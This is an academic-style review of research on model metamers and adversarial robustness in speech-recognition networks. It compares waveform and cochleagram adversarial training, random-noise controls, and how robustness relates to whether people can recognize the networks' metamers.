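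Feather and colleagues suspected that speech networks agreed more than image networks because every speech network in the comparison received a cochleagram as its input. To test this, they generated metamers by adjusting the cochleagram directly instead of the waveform. A network with a different seed then recognized fewer of these metamers. They suggested that the fixed cochlear processing makes the networks share some invariances.

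The fixed processing may also help by limiting the search to patterns that a sound can cause. Neighboring filters in the simulated ear overlap, so a sound that excites one usually excites the next. A search that adjusted the cochleagram instead of the waveform could produce patterns that no sound would cause, and two networks trained on real sounds may respond very differently to those patterns. In 2023, Feather and colleagues again found better transfer from a standard speech network than from a comparable image network, and again suggested that the shared cochlear processing might be responsible.

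Fixed processing can also discard information that people hear. Feather and colleagues made example metamers from DeepSpeech, a public speech-recognition network, and even those from early stages sounded unnatural. They attributed this to the network's input, which compactly summarizes the spectrum's overall shape over time and lacks much of the detail in a cochleagram. A simulated ear is therefore a useful constraint only if it preserves roughly the same information as a real one.

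### From metamers to adversarial training

The 2019 paper ends by connecting metamers with adversarial examples. It cites Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, who argued that the usual training loss leads to adversarial examples by making a classifier's final layer too invariant. The loss rewards a network for giving the right label, however few cues it uses. A network that relies on only a few cues can ignore large changes to everything else, which gives it strange metamers, and an attacker can change its answer by altering those cues.

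If the two faults have a common cause, techniques that reduce adversarial vulnerability might also help metamers transfer from one model to another. Feather and colleagues suggested this possibility but had not yet tested it, and their prediction was about networks, not human listeners. By 2020, they were working with Guillaume Leclerc and Aleksander Mądry on adversarial training to make their models more like human perception.

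## Adversarial training of speech networks with altered waveforms and cochleagrams

Feather and colleagues began the auditory part of their 2023 study by testing standard networks. Twenty people listened to natural speech and to metamers from eight stages of CochResNet50 and nine stages of CochCNN9. The listeners' recognition fell sharply for metamers from the late stages of both networks. These metamers sounded like noise, but the networks still assigned them the right words.

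Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2022), in *Model metamers illuminate divergences between biological and artificial neural networks*, a preprint of the same study, compared the listeners with the networks using an analysis of variance. Its F statistic compares the variation that an effect explains with the variation left over, and is close to 1 when there is no effect. For the overall gap between listeners and network, F was 468 for CochResNet50 and 552 for CochCNN9. The gap also depended on the stage, with F values of 227 and 189 respectively. The overall gap partly results from how the researchers selected metamers, but nothing in the procedure required people to do worse at late stages.

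Feather and colleagues stopped training their 2019 word networks at 57% accuracy. The standard CochResNet50 reached 87% on a similar test, but its late-stage metamers still sounded like noise.

People could not recognize the word in most late-stage metamers, even though they can follow a voice through a good deal of noise. The networks were trained on speech mixed with loud background sounds, which would explain some noise in the metamers but not the loss of a recognizable word.

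### What an attack can change

The speech networks first convert sound into a cochleagram using a fixed simulation of the ear, so an adversarial perturbation can be added before or after this step. A waveform attack alters the 40,000 samples of a two-second clip before they pass through the simulated ear. A cochleagram attack instead alters the simulated ear's output, which has 82,290 values (211 frequency bands by 390 time points).

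Attacking the waveform requires calculating how a change to each audio sample would affect the network's output. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021), which attacks a similar speech network, notes that every step of the cochleagram is differentiable, so the attack can backpropagate gradients from the network's output to the waveform.

A waveform attack can create only cochleagrams that some sound would produce. The waveform's 40,000 samples cannot independently control the cochleagram's 82,290 values, and neighboring filters overlap. An attack on the cochleagram itself can raise one band for 5 milliseconds and leave everything around it unchanged, which no sound could do. The only restrictions on this attack are the limit on its size and a ReLU that sets negative values to zero.

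The attacks also differ in how much of the limit a given change uses up. The simulated ear compresses each envelope by raising it to the power of 0.3:

| Envelope before | Envelope after | Change in envelope | Change in cochleagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0146 |
| 0.1 | 0.1001 | 0.0001 | 0.00015 |

The envelope changes by the same amount in both rows, but the cochleagram changes almost 100 times as much in the quiet case. A waveform attack can therefore make large changes to the quiet parts of a cochleagram with very little energy. For an attack on the cochleagram, a change of 0.0146 counts equally toward the limit wherever it occurs.

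Large changes to a waveform can also leave the cochleagram unchanged. For example, reversing the sign of every sample does not alter the envelopes, so the cochleagram stays the same. The distance between two waveforms is therefore a poor guide to how differently the network, or a listener, will respond to them.

### The networks and their random controls

For each training clip, Feather and colleagues searched for a harmful perturbation in five steps, each half as large as the limit ε (0.5 for an L2 limit of 1, for instance). The search could push the network toward any wrong word.

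The researchers chose perturbation limits large enough to make the networks robust but small enough that the networks could still do the task. They also trained control networks on random perturbations. For an L2 limit, the control perturbation pointed in a random direction. For the L∞ limit, it added either 0.002 or −0.002 to each sample at random.

The table lists all the networks. The second column gives the signal level relative to the largest allowed perturbation. Accuracy is the share of words each network recognized correctly in speech mixed with background sounds, without adversarial perturbations.

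| Training | Signal relative to perturbation | Accuracy of CochResNet50 | Accuracy of CochCNN9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 86.8% | 66.7% |
| Adversarial, waveform, L2, ε = 0.5 | 32.0 dB | 78.1% | Not tested |
| Adversarial, waveform, L2, ε = 1 | 26.0 dB | 70.5% | 48.1% |
| Adversarial, waveform, L∞, ε = 0.002 | 34.0 dB | 83.5% | 60.4% |
| Adversarial, cochleagram, L2, ε = 0.5 | 38.2 dB | 80.4% | 57.2% |
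| Adversarial, cochleagram, L2, ε = 1 | 32.2 dB | 71.4% | 48.0% |
| Random, waveform, L2, ε = 1 | 26.0 dB | 85.9% | 65.7% |
| Random, waveform, L∞, ε = 0.002 | 34.0 dB | 86.4% | 66.3% |
| Random, cochleagram, L2, ε = 1 | 32.2 dB | 86.6% | 66.7% |

Each training clip had a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, so its L2 norm was $0.1 \times \sqrt{40{,}000} = 20$. A waveform perturbation with an L2 norm of 1 is 20 times smaller, or 26 dB below the clip. Feather and colleagues say that perturbations this weak are unlikely to be salient, but do not guarantee that they are inaudible.

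Decibel values for cochleagrams are on a different scale from those for waveforms. Multiplying a sound's amplitude by ten raises its level by 20 dB, but because the cochleagram is compressed, its values only double, a rise of 6 dB. An ε of 1 in the waveform is therefore not equivalent to an ε of 1 in the cochleagram, and Feather and colleagues warn against comparing them directly.

Random perturbations do much less harm than adversarial ones of the same size. An adversarial perturbation of the waveform with a norm of 1 can point entirely in the direction that most damages the network's answer. A random perturbation with the same norm spreads its energy over 40,000 dimensions, so its component in that direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{40{,}000}$, or 0.005. The controls therefore test whether the direction of the perturbations matters or whether any small perturbation would have the same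 effect.

But the random-perturbation controls were easier than adversarial training. Random perturbations lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, while adversarial ones lowered it by 3 to 19 points. The small effect of the random perturbations is unsurprising, since the networks were already training on speech with far louder background sounds. If the adversarially trained networks did better on the metamer test, these controls could not rule out that other kinds of harder training would help too. A stricter control would use random noise loud enough to lower accuracy as much as the adversarial perturbations did.

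### Training on altered waveforms

Feather and colleagues tested the adversarially trained networks in four listening experiments with 20 people each. Each experiment covered one architecture and mainly one place of attack, either the waveform or the cochleagram. Each also retested the standard network, so the same people heard all the metamers being compared.

| Comparison | F | P | Partial η² |
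|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform training and standard training, four of five cases | Above 9.26 | Below 0.0075 | Above 0.33 |
| Waveform training and standard training, CochResNet50 with L2 ε = 1 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.015 |
| Waveform training and matching random perturbations | Above 4.76 | Below 0.0444 | Above 0.20 |
| Cochleagram training and standard training | Above 102.25 | Below 0.0001 | Above 0.84 |
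| Cochleagram training and waveform training with L2 ε = 1 | Above 4.6 | Below 0.04 | Above 0.19 |
| Cochleagram training and matching random perturbations | Above 145.07 | Below 0.0001 | Above 0.88 |

Partial η² is the variation explained by the difference between two networks, as a share of that variation plus the unexplained variation in how much the difference affects each listener. With 20 listeners and two networks, it follows from F:

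$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{F}{F + 19}$$

Partial η² depends on how consistent a gain is across listeners as well as how large it is. If each of the 20 listeners recognized exactly 3 percentage points more metamers from one network than from the other, partial η² would be 1. A value of 0.84 therefore does not mean that people recognized 84% of the metamers, or that the gain was two and a half times as large as one with a value of 0.33.

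Adversarial training on waveforms made metamers more recognizable in four of the five comparisons. CochCNN9 improved with both types of perturbation, and CochResNet50 improved with the L∞ limit of 0.002 and the L2 limit of 0.5. These gains are reasonably secure, since all four have P values below 0.01, the threshold under a strict correction for five comparisons. Cochleagrams of the metamers also looked less like noise.

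The tests average over all the stages of a network, which probably makes the gains look smaller than they are at late stages. People can recognize most early-stage metamers regardless of training, so there is little room for improvement there, and training cannot improve the cochleagram stage at all because it is fixed. However, averaging provides more data, since the average over CochResNet50's eight stages uses roughly 1,300 answers, compared with about 160 for a single stage.

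Adversarially trained networks also did better than the matching random controls in all four waveform comparisons. At least one of these results was fairly weak, with a P value just under 0.0444, and would not be significant after a strict correction for four comparisons. Even so, the controls make it unlikely that just any small perturbation would produce the same benefit.

In one of the four comparisons, metamers from the adversarially trained CochResNet50 with an L2 limit of 1 were more recognizable than those from its random control, but no more recognizable than those from the standard network. Random perturbations may have made the control's metamers slightly less recognizable than the standard network's. Or the true difference may be small in both cases, and variation among listeners and clips made only one of them statistically significant. Either way, an advantage over the random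 control is not enough to show that adversarial training improved on the standard network.

### Why one network did not improve

CochResNet50 with an L2 limit of 1 was the only adversarially trained speech network in the study to show no overall gain. The estimated effect was tiny and not close to significant. But the test averages over stages, so gains at some stages could have canceled losses at others.

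The most obvious explanation is that the limit was too large. The same architecture improved when the limit was 0.5, and a limit of 1 reduced its accuracy from 86.8% to 70.5%. A network that became worse at recognizing words might also have lost some features that people need.

But lost accuracy can't be the whole explanation. The same limit reduced the accuracy of CochCNN9 even more, from 66.7% to 48.1%, yet its metamers became more recognizable. The accuracy of CochResNet50 also fell, to 71.4%, when it was trained on altered cochleagrams with an L2 limit of 1, and its metamers improved greatly.

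These comparisons also help address the weakness of the random controls. The CochResNet50 that lost 16 points of accuracy gained nothing, so difficult training is not sufficient, though it might still be necessary.

Another possibility is that the perturbations sometimes changed what people would hear. The L2 norm limits total energy but allows an attack to concentrate it. Suppose an attack puts everything into a 10-millisecond pause, which has 200 samples. The table shows how strong the resulting burst could be, compared with the average level of the clip:

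| Limit on the waveform | Largest even amplitude over 200 samples | Level relative to the clip |
|---|---|---|
| L2, ε = 1 | 0.071 | −3 dB |
| L2, ε = 0.5 | 0.035 | −9 dB |
| L∞, ε = 0.002 | 0.002 | −34 dB |

A burst only 3 dB below the average level of the speech would be easy to hear in a pause, and might resemble the release of a consonant such as "t". A network that learns to ignore such bursts could lose a cue that people use. The L∞ limit prevents this by restricting every sample, which might be one reason it worked for both architectures. This is only a guess, because nobody has checked whether the attacks concentrated their energy in such bursts, and CochCNN9 improved under the same L2 limit.

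Feather and colleagues ran a pilot to choose their sample size, and its results are at least consistent with the idea that the type of limit matters. The pilot included two CochResNet50 networks, one trained with the L∞ limit of 0.002 and the other with the L2 limit of 1. The difference between them varied with the stage (partial η² = 0.37). Both were adversarially trained on waveforms, so we can predict little about how a particular network's metamers will sound from knowing only that it had this kind of training.

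Chance in training could also be responsible. The study has only one network for each combination of architecture and perturbation, so a result may depend on that network's random starting weights. The statistical tests assess whether a result is likely to hold for other listeners, not whether it would hold for another CochResNet50 trained in the same way. Training several networks with each limit would be the simplest way to check.

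### Training on altered cochleagrams

All four networks trained on altered cochleagrams had more recognizable metamers than the standard networks, and the effect was very consistent across listeners. Random changes to the cochleagram did not produce this benefit (partial η² was above 0.88 in both comparisons with random controls).

Metamers from networks trained on altered cochleagrams were also more recognizable than those from networks trained on altered waveforms. But the comparison included only one waveform-trained network for each architecture, the one with an L2 limit of 1. For CochResNet50, this network had not improved on standard training. The result therefore doesn't show that cochleagram training is better than the waveform training that worked for CochResNet50, which used an L∞ limit of 0.002 or an L2 limit of 0.5.

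The effect sizes cannot settle this either, because Feather and colleagues give only a lower bound for each group of results. Partial η² was about 0.84 for the weakest gain from cochleagram training and about 0.33 for the weakest of the four gains from waveform training. The strongest gain from waveform training could have been much closer to the cochleagram results.

The comparison is fairer for CochCNN9, because waveform training with an L2 limit of 1 had made its metamers more recognizable. Cochleagram training still did better, though the advantage may have been modest. At least one of the four comparisons between the two methods had an F of only about 4.6, and it probably involved CochCNN9, because the waveform-trained CochResNet50 was no better than the standard network, which cochleagram training beat by a wide margin.

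The strength of the two kinds of training is also hard to compare because their limits have different units, but accuracy gives a rough comparison. With an L2 limit of 1, CochResNet50 scored 70.5% after waveform training and 71.4% after cochleagram training, and CochCNN9 scored 48.1% and 48.0%. By this measure the two kinds of training were about equally demanding, but the cochleagram-trained networks had more recognizable metamers. This advantage remained with a cochleagram limit of 0.5, which lowered accuracy less in both architectures, so it probably did not come simply from stronger perturbations.

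### Why the cochleagram might be a better place to attack

Feather and colleagues found that cochleagram training also gave networks substantial robustness to attacks on the waveform. Because this training uses patterns that no sound could produce, the networks might have learned to withstand those patterns and remained vulnerable to altered sounds.

Their experiments do not establish why cochleagram training worked better, but the differences between the two attacks suggest several explanations.

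The cochleagram imitates the ear, so it may reflect how similar two sounds seem to people better than the waveform does. Adversarial training should work best when all the inputs within the perturbation limit sound alike to listeners.

The greater freedom of the cochleagram attack could also be responsible. It can alter each value separately, so it can exploit a network's reliance on any small group of values. A network trained against it may have to use evidence spread over many frequency bands and times, which would make its metamers more likely to sound like the word.

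These two explanations could be separated with an attack that alters the waveform but limits the change in the cochleagram. If $c(x)$ is the cochleagram of a sound $x$, the attack would have to satisfy

$$\lVert c(x + \delta) - c(x) \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon$$

This attack would measure distance in the cochleagram but could produce only patterns that come from real sounds. If training with it worked as well as ordinary cochleagram training, the advantage of cochleagram training would probably come from how distance is measured. If it worked no better than waveform training, the advantage would more likely come from the freedom to create patterns that no real sound could produce.

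A third explanation is that the waveform attacks used in training may have been weaker than the limit allowed. Compression makes the slope very steep where the sound is quiet and shallow where it is loud, so a waveform attack may need more than five steps to find the most harmful change. An attack on the cochleagram avoids this problem because it starts after the compression. The similar losses of accuracy are evidence against this explanation, but repeating waveform training with 20 or 50 steps would test it directly.

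### How resistance to small changes could affect metamers

A small example shows one way that learning to withstand tiny perturbations could make metamers easier to recognize. Suppose a recording has two cues, $a$ and $b$. Both equal 1 when the word is "bird" and −1 when it is "desk". A network computes a single activation and classifies the word as "bird" if the activation is positive.

| Activation | Smallest L2 change that can alter the answer | Metamer of (1, 1) found from a start of (0, 0) |
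|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | (1, 0) |
| $a + b$ | 1.41 | (1, 1) |

Both networks label the original recordings correctly, so accuracy on them gives no reason to prefer either network. But an attack with an L2 limit of 1.2 can fool the network that uses only $a$, by lowering that cue below zero, and cannot fool the network that adds both cues. Adversarial training would therefore favor using both.

The metamers also change. A search that starts from (0, 0) and matches only $a$ leaves $b$ at 0, so the resulting sound lacks that cue. A listener who needs both cues would not recognize the word. When the network sums the cues, gradient descent raises them equally and arrives at the original recording.

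Random perturbations would do much less to make a realistic network use both cues. In tens of thousands of dimensions, they would rarely push far enough against $a$ to change the answer, so a network that relied on $a$ alone could keep doing so.

A network with better metamers does not necessarily have fewer invariances. Each network in the table ignores one direction, but a search that starts from (0, 0) never finds metamers such as (3, −1) for the network that adds the cues.

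### Metamers that stayed unrecognizable

Even after adversarial training with altered waveforms or cochleagrams, many metamers from late stages remained unrecognizable. In every network that Feather and colleagues tested, people recognized late-stage metamers less often than natural speech.

Adversarial training on waveforms covers only sounds within an L2 distance of 1 from each training clip, and the clip itself has a norm of 20. A noise with the same energy but no relation to the clip would typically be $\sqrt{20^2 + 20^2}$, or about 28, away from it, which is 28 times the size of the largest perturbation used in training. Any improvement in noise-like metamers therefore has to come from features that the network learned close to real speech and that also constrain its responses much farther away.

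## Whether more robust networks have more recognizable metamers

Adversarially trained speech networks withstand small attacks better than standard networks do, and most of them also have more recognizable metamers. If greater robustness makes metamers more recognizable, then even among adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones should tend to have more recognizable metamers. Feather and colleagues looked for this pattern in 2023 and found little sign of it, although their evidence is much stronger for vision networks than for auditory ones.

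### Scoring the robustness of 17 speech networks

The comparison covered all 17 speech networks from the training experiments: two standard networks, six trained on random perturbations and nine trained on adversarial ones. Feather and colleagues attacked every network, including those trained on altered cochleagrams, by altering the waveform. As in training, the attacks could push a network toward any wrong word, but they took 64 steps instead of five. The test clips contained speech mixed with background sounds, and the researchers repeated the measurement on five random samples of 1,024 clips.

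One attack had an L2 limit of $10^{-0.5}$, or about 0.32. The other had an L∞ limit of $10^{-2.5}$, or about 0.0032. If $A_2$ and $A_\infty$ are a network's accuracies under these attacks and $A_0$ is its accuracy without an attack, its robustness score is

$$R = \frac{A_2 + A_\infty}{2A_0}.$$

Dividing by $A_0$ matters because the networks' ordinary accuracy ranged from 48% to 87%. A network that fell from 80% to an average of 40% under attack would score 0.5, while one that fell from 48% to 36% would score 0.75, even though the first would still recognize more of the attacked words.

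For recognizability, Feather and colleagues used metamers from the last convolutional stage of CochCNN9 and the last block of CochResNet50.

### How two groups can produce a correlation

Across the 17 networks, robustness and metamer recognizability had a rank correlation of 0.63 (P = 0.004). Feather and colleagues attribute the correlation to the overall difference between the adversarially trained networks and the rest. They saw no obvious relationship among the adversarially trained networks alone.

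Four imaginary networks show how this can happen. A rank of 4 means the most robust network or the most recognizable metamers.

| Network | Training | Robustness rank | Recognizability rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| B | Standard | 2 | 1 |
| C | Adversarial | 3 | 4 |
| D | Adversarial | 4 | 3 |

Each network's two ranks differ by 1, so the squared differences $d^2$ add up to 4. With $n = 4$ networks, the rank correlation is

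$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{4 \times 15} = 0.6.$$

Yet within each pair, the more robust network has less recognizable metamers. For example, D is more robust than C, but its metamers are less recognizable, the opposite of what one would predict from the 0.6.

The same reasoning applies to the real networks. If all nine adversarially trained networks ranked above the other eight on both measures, and the order within each group were random, the correlation would average 0.75, higher than the 0.63 that Feather and colleagues observed. The difference between the groups is therefore enough to explain the whole correlation.

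That difference cannot show that robustness makes metamers recognizable, because adversarial training has other effects that could also change the metamers. For instance, it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and it may change which features of speech a network relies on.

### Larger comparisons in vision

Feather and colleagues had more image networks to compare. They first tested 26, five of which were adversarially trained, using metamers from the final stage. The correlation between robustness and metamer recognizability was 0.73, and they again attributed most of it to the difference between the adversarially trained networks and the rest.

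"Most" seems right, but the difference between the groups cannot explain the whole correlation. Because one group has only five networks, the average correlation would be only 0.47 if the groups were perfectly separated and the order within each were random. The rest probably comes mainly from the other 21 networks, among which the more robust ones must have tended to have slightly more recognizable metamers. Those 21 also differ in architecture and training data, so robustness may not be the reason.

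In a second comparison, Feather and colleagues removed the group difference by testing only adversarially trained networks, using 25 from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. The networks varied considerably in both robustness and metamer recognizability, but the correlation between the two was only 0.31 and not statistically significant (P = 0.099). They concluded that something about adversarial training makes metamers more recognizable, but that "robustness per se does not drive the effect". No one has run a comparable test on a large set of adversarially trained speech networks.

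*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) found a similar lack of correlation using a different measure of agreement with people. The researchers used an image generator to search for pictures that two robust classifiers would confidently label differently, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. On the same 1,008 pictures, 17 other robust classifiers agreed with people's choices 61% to 73% of the time, while the majority choice of the other viewers predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time.

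The classifiers' accuracy under attack ranged from 42% to 64%, but the more robust ones did not match people's judgments more often. Ordinary accuracy and network size didn't predict agreement either. The result shows that robustness scores can be a poor guide to how closely a network's judgments match people's on unusual inputs. It doesn't directly test whether robustness makes metamers more recognizable, because these pictures are not metamers.

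Among robust networks, architecture may also affect how recognizable metamers are. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) describes images made to match several networks at once. Those made from robust convolutional networks looked natural and were recognizable. Those made from robust transformers, which let every part of an image influence every other part, also looked natural but scored low on recognizability. Classifiers produced these scores, so people might have found the images easier to recognize.

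"Robustness" can also mean coping with images unlike those in the training set, such as silhouettes, line drawings or blurred photographs. Training on much larger datasets improves this ability, and Feather and colleagues included several networks trained that way among their 26. They found no significant correlation between the networks' scores on two standard tests of this ability and how recognizable their metamers were (ρ = −0.16 and −0.17). They did not run an equivalent test for speech, such as one with unfamiliar accents or heavy reverberation.

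### Two networks with similar robustness

Feather and colleagues also compared two versions of AlexNet, an early convolutional network for images, that had become more robust by means other than adversarial training.

LowpassAlexNet smooths its signals before downsampling them, which reduces aliasing much as smoothed pooling did in the 2019 speech networks. VOneAlexNet begins with fixed filters modeled on the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see, and adds random noise to their output during training. Feather and colleagues stopped training LowpassAlexNet early so that its ordinary accuracy (47.6%) would be just below VOneAlexNet's (47.8%). That way, if LowpassAlexNet's metamers were more recognizable, better overall performance could not be the reason.

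The two networks did not differ significantly in robustness under any of three types of attack, and both were more robust than the standard AlexNet. They were also similarly resistant to "fooling images", which look meaningless to people but are confidently labeled as objects by a network. Yet Feather and colleagues found that people recognized far more of LowpassAlexNet's metamers than the other network's (F = 71.7, P < 0.0001).

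The comparison is good evidence that similarly robust networks can differ in how recognizable their metamers are. It doesn't rule out an effect of robustness, since reduced aliasing could add to any benefit from robustness. The advantage in recognizability also appeared mainly at intermediate stages, whereas the correlations across image networks used only the final stage.

There is also some doubt about how robust VOneAlexNet is. Hoak, Li and McDaniel, in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared 144 image networks but excluded all seven VOne networks because their gradients interfered with the attacks. Misleading gradients can make an attack fail even when a harmful perturbation exists, so Hoak and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated the robustness of VOne networks. If VOneAlexNet is the less robust of the two, its less recognizable metamers would fit the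 idea that robustness makes metamers more recognizable.

This concern is weaker for the version that Feather and colleagues tested. Noise that changes at every step is a common reason that gradients mislead an attack, and they avoided it by using a single noise sample throughout. This lowered VOneAlexNet's measured robustness, but it was still clearly more robust than the standard AlexNet. Attacks that don't use gradients would be a further check.

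### Why robustness does not guarantee recognizable metamers

These results are possible because, as the four sets of sounds showed, robustness requires a network to treat at least a certain set of sounds as "bird", while the metamer test requires it to represent only sounds within a certain set as equivalent to a recording of "bird".

Even two networks that always give the same answer as each other can have different metamers. The example is again a sound with two cues, $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1 in a recording of "bird". Each network below answers "bird" when $a + b$ is positive and "desk" otherwise.

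| Activations at the chosen stage | Metamers of (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| $a + b$ | Every sound whose cues add up to 2, such as (3, −1) |
| $a$ and $b$ separately | Only sounds with the same cues, (1, 1) |

The networks give the same answer to every sound, so they are equally robust to every attack. But a listener who needs both cues would not recognize (3, −1), which is a metamer only for the first network. Robustness depends only on a network's final answers, while metamers depend on the information that remains at a particular stage.

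The distance between metamers and natural images also matters. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training directly guides a classifier only within a small region around each natural image. Two networks could be equally reliable inside these regions but behave very differently outside them, where noise-like metamers typically lie.

Robustness and recognizability may still tend to rise together, since resisting attacks can lead a network to use more of the cues that listeners need. Only experiments can show whether this happens often enough to produce a correlation, because the answer depends on the networks.

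### Whether the speech comparison could have missed a relationship

With only nine adversarially trained speech networks, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would miss it about three times in four.

The networks were also fairly similar to one another, since their training used only a few perturbation limits. Robustness might have a clear effect over a wider range, just as the effect of age on height is easier to see among children of all ages than among nine-year-olds.

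Measurement noise makes a relationship even harder to detect within such a narrow group. Feather and colleagues estimated the reliability of their recognizability scores by comparing two halves of the listeners. It was between 0.80 and 0.83 for the stages that best predicted brain responses, which may not be the stages used here. Reliability is the share of variation that reflects real differences, so a reliability of 0.81 means that 19% of the variation is noise. That much noise would shrink a correlation across all 17 networks by only about a tenth.

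But suppose the nine adversarially trained networks have only a quarter as much real variation, or 0.20, with the same amount of noise. The reliability of their scores would then be 0.20/(0.20 + 0.19), or about 0.51. Even if the robustness scores were perfectly accurate, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about

$$0.6 \times \sqrt{0.51} \approx 0.43.$$

Mixing CochResNet50 and CochCNN9 could also hide a relationship. Suppose two networks of one architecture have robustness and recognizability ranks of (1, 3) and (2, 4), and two of the other have ranks of (3, 1) and (4, 2). The more robust network has the more recognizable metamers within each architecture, but the correlation across all four networks is −0.6.

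The choice of attack may also have obscured a relationship. Feather and colleagues scored robustness only with attacks on the waveform, which resemble the training of some networks more than others. Networks trained on altered cochleagrams tended to have more recognizable metamers, but the scores don't measure how well they withstand attacks on the cochleagram. These networks might rank higher if robustness were scored with both kinds of attack.

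The lack of an obvious relationship among the speech networks is weak evidence that none exists. The set of 25 image networks is a better test because it is larger and more varied. Its correlation between robustness and recognizability is 0.31, with a rough 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 0.63. A near-perfect relationship is therefore unlikely in image networks, but a moderate one remains plausible.

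Later work on hearing has not tested this, since *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2025) compared just one standard speech network with one adversarially trained network. A better experiment would be to train many copies of a single speech network, with perturbation limits from very small to very large and several random starting points for each limit. If recognizability rose steadily with robustness, differences in architecture could not explain the rise. If it rose with the first small perturbations and then leveled off, adversarial training would matter much more than the amount of robustness it produced.

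## Networks made robust by noise in the simulated ear

Speech networks can also become robust without adversarial training. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather, Le and colleagues added random noise to the output of the simulated ear and trained the network to recognize words as usual.

The idea came from vision research. Neurons respond a little differently each time an animal sees the same image. Dapello, Marques and colleagues imitated this variability by placing a simulated visual cortex with noisy responses at the front of image networks (*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs*, 2020). The networks became more robust without adversarial training. It was unclear whether this would also work for hearing, because speech networks already train on recordings full of background noise.

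### A different cochleagram every time

The noisy speech network has the same architecture as CochResNet50 and recognizes the same 793 words. Before the first trained layer, it adds a separate random number to each of the cochleagram's 82,290 values. It draws new numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ each time it processes a clip, so repeating a clip produces a different cochleagram.

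For the image networks, recordings from macaque neurons determined how much noise to add. Such data are harder to get for hearing, so Dapello, Feather and colleagues trained speech networks with five levels of noise and measured how robust each one was:

| σ | Average cochleagram value divided by σ |
|---|---|
| 0.03125 | 4.44 |
| 0.0625 | 2.22 |
| 0.125 | 1.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 |

Robustness peaked at σ = 0.125, where the noise is almost as large as the average signal.

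They compared this network with a standard one and with one adversarially trained on altered waveforms, using an L∞ limit of 0.001 and up to five attack steps per clip. The test attacks altered clean speech over 32 steps. Under attack, the noisy network was only slightly less accurate than the adversarially trained one. It took about 18 hours to train, compared with 114 for the adversarially trained network on the same hardware.

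When the researchers switched the noise off during both the attack and the test, the network lost some of its robustness but was still clearly more robust than the standard network. The same ranking held for L2 attacks. Training with noise must therefore have changed what the later layers learned.

Dapello, Feather and colleagues did not aim to build a fully defended network, and they note that people can often hear the attacks that change a speech network's answer.

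### Checking that the attacks were strong enough

Noise can make a network look more robust than it is, because the gradients used to guide an attack vary each time they are computed and can point it in the wrong direction.

Dapello, Feather and colleagues therefore calculated the slopes eight times at each step, with fresh noise each time, and followed the average. Suppose the true slope for one sample is 1, and the noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2. A single calculation then has the wrong sign 31% of the time. Averaging eight reduces the standard deviation to $2/\sqrt{8}$, or about 0.71, and the sign is wrong only 8% of the time. An L∞ attack uses only the sign of each slope, so averaging makes it much more effective.

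Averaging more than eight calculations did not strengthen the attacks further. Taking more steps lowered the network's accuracy, as expected if the slopes are informative. The test with the noise switched off is a stronger check, because the slopes are then exact. Together, these results make it unlikely that the network only seemed robust because the attacks were weak.

### Why this noise helped when other noise did not

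In 2023, Feather and colleagues used random cochleagram perturbations as a control. These perturbations did not produce the benefits of adversarial training, but they were tiny. With an L2 norm of 1 over 82,290 values, they typically changed each value by about 0.0035. The noise in the most robust network is about 36 times larger.

The example of a sound with two cues shows why the size of the noise matters. Both cues are 1 for "bird" and −1 for "desk". If independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to each cue, a network that uses only the first cue is wrong 16% of the time, while one that adds the cues is wrong 8% of the time, because the noise in the two cues partly cancels. Training would therefore favor using both cues, just as adversarial training did. With a standard deviation of 0.0035, both networks would almost never be wrong, so training would favor neither.

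Loud noise does not always help. The standard network trained on speech mixed with background sounds up to ten times as powerful as the speech, yet it remained vulnerable. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, tested this kind of training on four speech recognizers. They trained each one on unaltered recordings and again on recordings with background noise, reverberation and changes of speed. They then tried to make the recognizers transcribe sentences of the attacker's choice.

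| Recognizer | Successful attacks, unaltered training | Successful attacks, noisy training | Increase in loudness of the perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2seq 1 | 88.3% | 74.0% | 3.3 dB |
| Seq2seq 2 | 98.3% | 96.0% | 4.3 dB |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 1.4 dB |
| Wav2vec | 100% | 100% | 0.0 dB |

Pizzi and colleagues conclude that noisy training improves robustness, but it helped substantially only for the two seq2seq recognizers. When wav2vec was trained on recordings altered only in speed, attackers needed perturbations 5.8 dB louder, and this benefit disappeared when the training also included noise and reverberation. That is hard to explain unless results vary a good deal between training runs.

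Noise in the simulated ear may work better because it reaches the quiet parts of the cochleagram, where a low-energy waveform attack can have the most effect. In the earlier example of a quiet envelope, the cochleagram changed by 0.0146, which is small compared with noise of 0.125. Background sounds in a recording cover these quiet parts less completely because they have pauses and quiet frequency bands.

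This explanation is plausible but untested. The fixed filters of the simulated ear may matter too, since Dapello, Marques and colleagues found that noise protected image networks less when it was added after an ordinary learned filter. A direct test would be to train copies of one speech network with equally disruptive noise added to the waveform, to the cochleagram or after the first trained layer.

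### Measuring the spread of a network's responses

Two networks can be equally robust for different reasons. To look for such differences, Dapello, Feather and colleagues made 50 slightly altered versions of each of 100 clips and recorded the activations at each stage of the networks. If each unit's activation is one coordinate, the 50 versions of a clip form a cloud of points called a manifold.

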